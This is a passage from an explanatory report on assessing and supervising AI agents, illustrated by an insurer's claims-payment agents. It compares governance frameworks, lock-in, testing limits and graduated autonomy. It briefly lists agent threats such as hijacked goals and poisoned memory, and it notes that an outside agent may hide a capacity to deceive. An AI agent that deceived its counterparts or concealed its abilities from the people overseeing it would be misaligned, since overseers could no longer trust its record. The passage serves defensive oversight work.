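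The trial gives the insurer an estimate of its own switching cost, which the French competition authority's inquiry could not provide for the market. The insurer can compare this cost with a price rise or with the losses from a bad update. The estimate will probably be too low, since a trial leaves out retraining the whole staff and moving every live claim. A shorter drill, in which the insurer disconnects its main supplier for a day and pays urgent claims by other means, would test whether it can survive an outage. An insurer that passes this drill could still find a permanent move too expensive.

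### Three published frameworks

A company can base its assessment on existing guides. Three widely used ones were published between December 2025 and February 2026, each with a different purpose.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is the closest of the three to a manager's guide. It advises companies to assess and limit the risks before deployment, make particular people accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users do their part. It also says agents should have their own identities in the company's access system rather than use an employee's, and warns that interaction between agents can produce unpredictable outcomes and cascades.

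The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published by a software security non-profit, lists threats including hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents and cascading failures. OWASP recommends checking an agent's authority at every sensitive action and limiting in advance how much damage one fault can do. For the insurer, such a limit could be a daily maximum on total payments.

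The third guide, from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, adapts NIST's general risk management framework to agents and keeps its four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It covers the widest range of risks and advises companies to trust no request by default, so that a system verifies every attempt to gain access.

| Pathway | Singapore | OWASP | Berkeley |
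|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that spread between agents | Warns of cascades and unpredictable interaction | Separate entry, with limits on damage | Covers interaction between agents as a system-level risk |
| Supervision that fails | Accountability and human checkpoints | Mainly people's misplaced trust in agents | Human control and monitoring in use |
| Lock-in | Not a main topic | Covers compromised components, not dependence on a supplier | Inherits NIST's attention to third-party failures, not switching costs |

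An insurer that followed all three would have a good list of ways an attacker or a faulty agent could cause a wrong payment. It would have much less help deciding how many claims a reviewer can check in a day, and almost none estimating the cost of leaving its supplier. The 2026 study by Reid and colleagues has the same gap, as it mentions lock-in only briefly, for instance where suppliers' identity systems don't work together.

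Risk assessments can miss lock-in because security specialists look for attackers and faults, and a supplier that raises its prices is neither. Timing probably matters too. Companies do most of their assessment before launch, when their agents have no memory stored on the platform and leaving would be easy. Lock-in looks harmless then but grows every month afterwards, so a company needs to repeat its trial move to another platform every year or so.

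### What an assessment before launch can't establish

The claims system is fairly easy to assess because its agents can do only a few things. No one can list everything a general-purpose office agent might do with access to email, files and a web browser. According to Reid and colleagues, conventional risk management calls for a full description of each new activity before anyone approves it. An assessor who can't get one may refuse approval, or may grant it only after the company has restricted the agent enough that its activity can be fully described.

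Even agents with a short list of possible actions can produce too many combinations to test. If each agent can be in three relevant states, three agents have 27 combinations and ten have 59,049. Testers would have to run each combination several times, because the agents don't always respond the same way. They therefore test a simplified system, which may lack the interaction that later causes trouble.

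The system also changes after it passes the test. Agents adapt to one another's output, the supplier updates the model, and staff add new connections. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a booking agent performs well in a marketplace with a few competing agents. Six months later it faces dozens, which have adapted their strategies to win scarce places, so the test result is out of date even though the company changed nothing.

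Companies can reduce this problem by repeating the same set of test cases every month and comparing the results with those from launch. If the results change, the agents are behaving differently, whatever the cause. Unchanged results are less informative, because the agents may handle the old cases as well as before but fail on a kind of claim that didn't exist when the company wrote the tests. Companies therefore have to keep adding recent cases.

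Testing is weakest where agents from several organisations interact. The insurer can build a simulated repair agent and test its own agents against it, but it has to guess how the real one behaves. A marketplace could provide a shared test environment and require members to use it. Reid and colleagues describe methods for such testing as an active area of research. No organisation has a general duty to carry out these tests, and on the open web none could require others to take part.

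A joint test also can't prove that another company's agent will behave well later. A single example of deception would show that the agent is capable of it, but honest answers, however many, don't rule it out, particularly if the agent's owner gains from hiding the ability. The insurer therefore learns more by testing how much damage a dishonest outside agent could do than by trying to establish that a particular one is honest.

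### Approval in advance or a record of performance

Some practitioners complain that assessment keeps useful systems out of production. Reid and colleagues agree that many agents never get past the experimental stage because assessors won't approve behaviour they can't describe or guarantee. They give no figure for how many, and McKinsey found in its survey that large companies are scaling agents anyway, so the problem may be limited to more general and autonomous agents. For those, the complaint is partly justified. Requiring a guarantee doesn't help assessors tell good agents from bad ones, since neither can meet it, and the existing process can also harm customers, for example when staff take three weeks to pay a claim.

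Reid and colleagues mention two alternatives. An agent could submit each plan for approval, which would give the assessor a specific list of actions to judge instead of everything the agent might ever do, but the extra work could overload reviewers. The agent could also be treated like an apprentice and given more freedom as evidence of good work accumulates. Amazon's cloud business similarly recommends that systems start under mandatory human oversight and automatically lose autonomy when a security problem appears.

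The advantage of the apprentice model is that it uses evidence from real work, which no test before launch can supply. But as Reid and colleagues point out, an agent can't answer for a mistake as an apprentice can, so a person has to remain accountable for each decision to give it more freedom. Each decision may also apply to hundreds of identical copies of the agent.

A good record is also weak evidence of how an agent will handle conditions it hasn't met. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent, for example, had a good record on her test inbox. Similarly, a year of correct $200 payments doesn't show how the insurer's agents would handle a claim for a burned-down house. The problem is worse when failures are severe. A record of 3,000 claims without an error is still compatible with one failure in 1,000. At that rate, failures that cost $200 each would average 20 cents per claim, but failures that cost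 $200,000 each would average $200 per claim.

The record's accuracy also depends on the reviewers. Reviewers who approve everything will give a bad agent an almost perfect record, and the company will then give it more freedom. The apprentice model therefore requires planted errors to test how many mistakes reviewers catch. If they catch 60% of the planted errors, the insurer should assume that the agent's record leaves out about 40% of its mistakes.

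On balance, gradual extension is the better approach for actions that are easy to reverse and do little harm if they go wrong, because waiting for a complete assessment does more harm than it prevents. The insurer could let its agents pay claims up to $500, raise the limit to $2,000 after 3,000 claims without a detected error, and lower it automatically after a model update until the agents have passed the tests again. For actions that it can't reverse or can't afford to get wrong, such as a $200,000 payment, a record on small claims is no substitute for a person's approval. The insurer would also have to keep enough reviewers for those claims, even if the agents had seemed not to need them for years.
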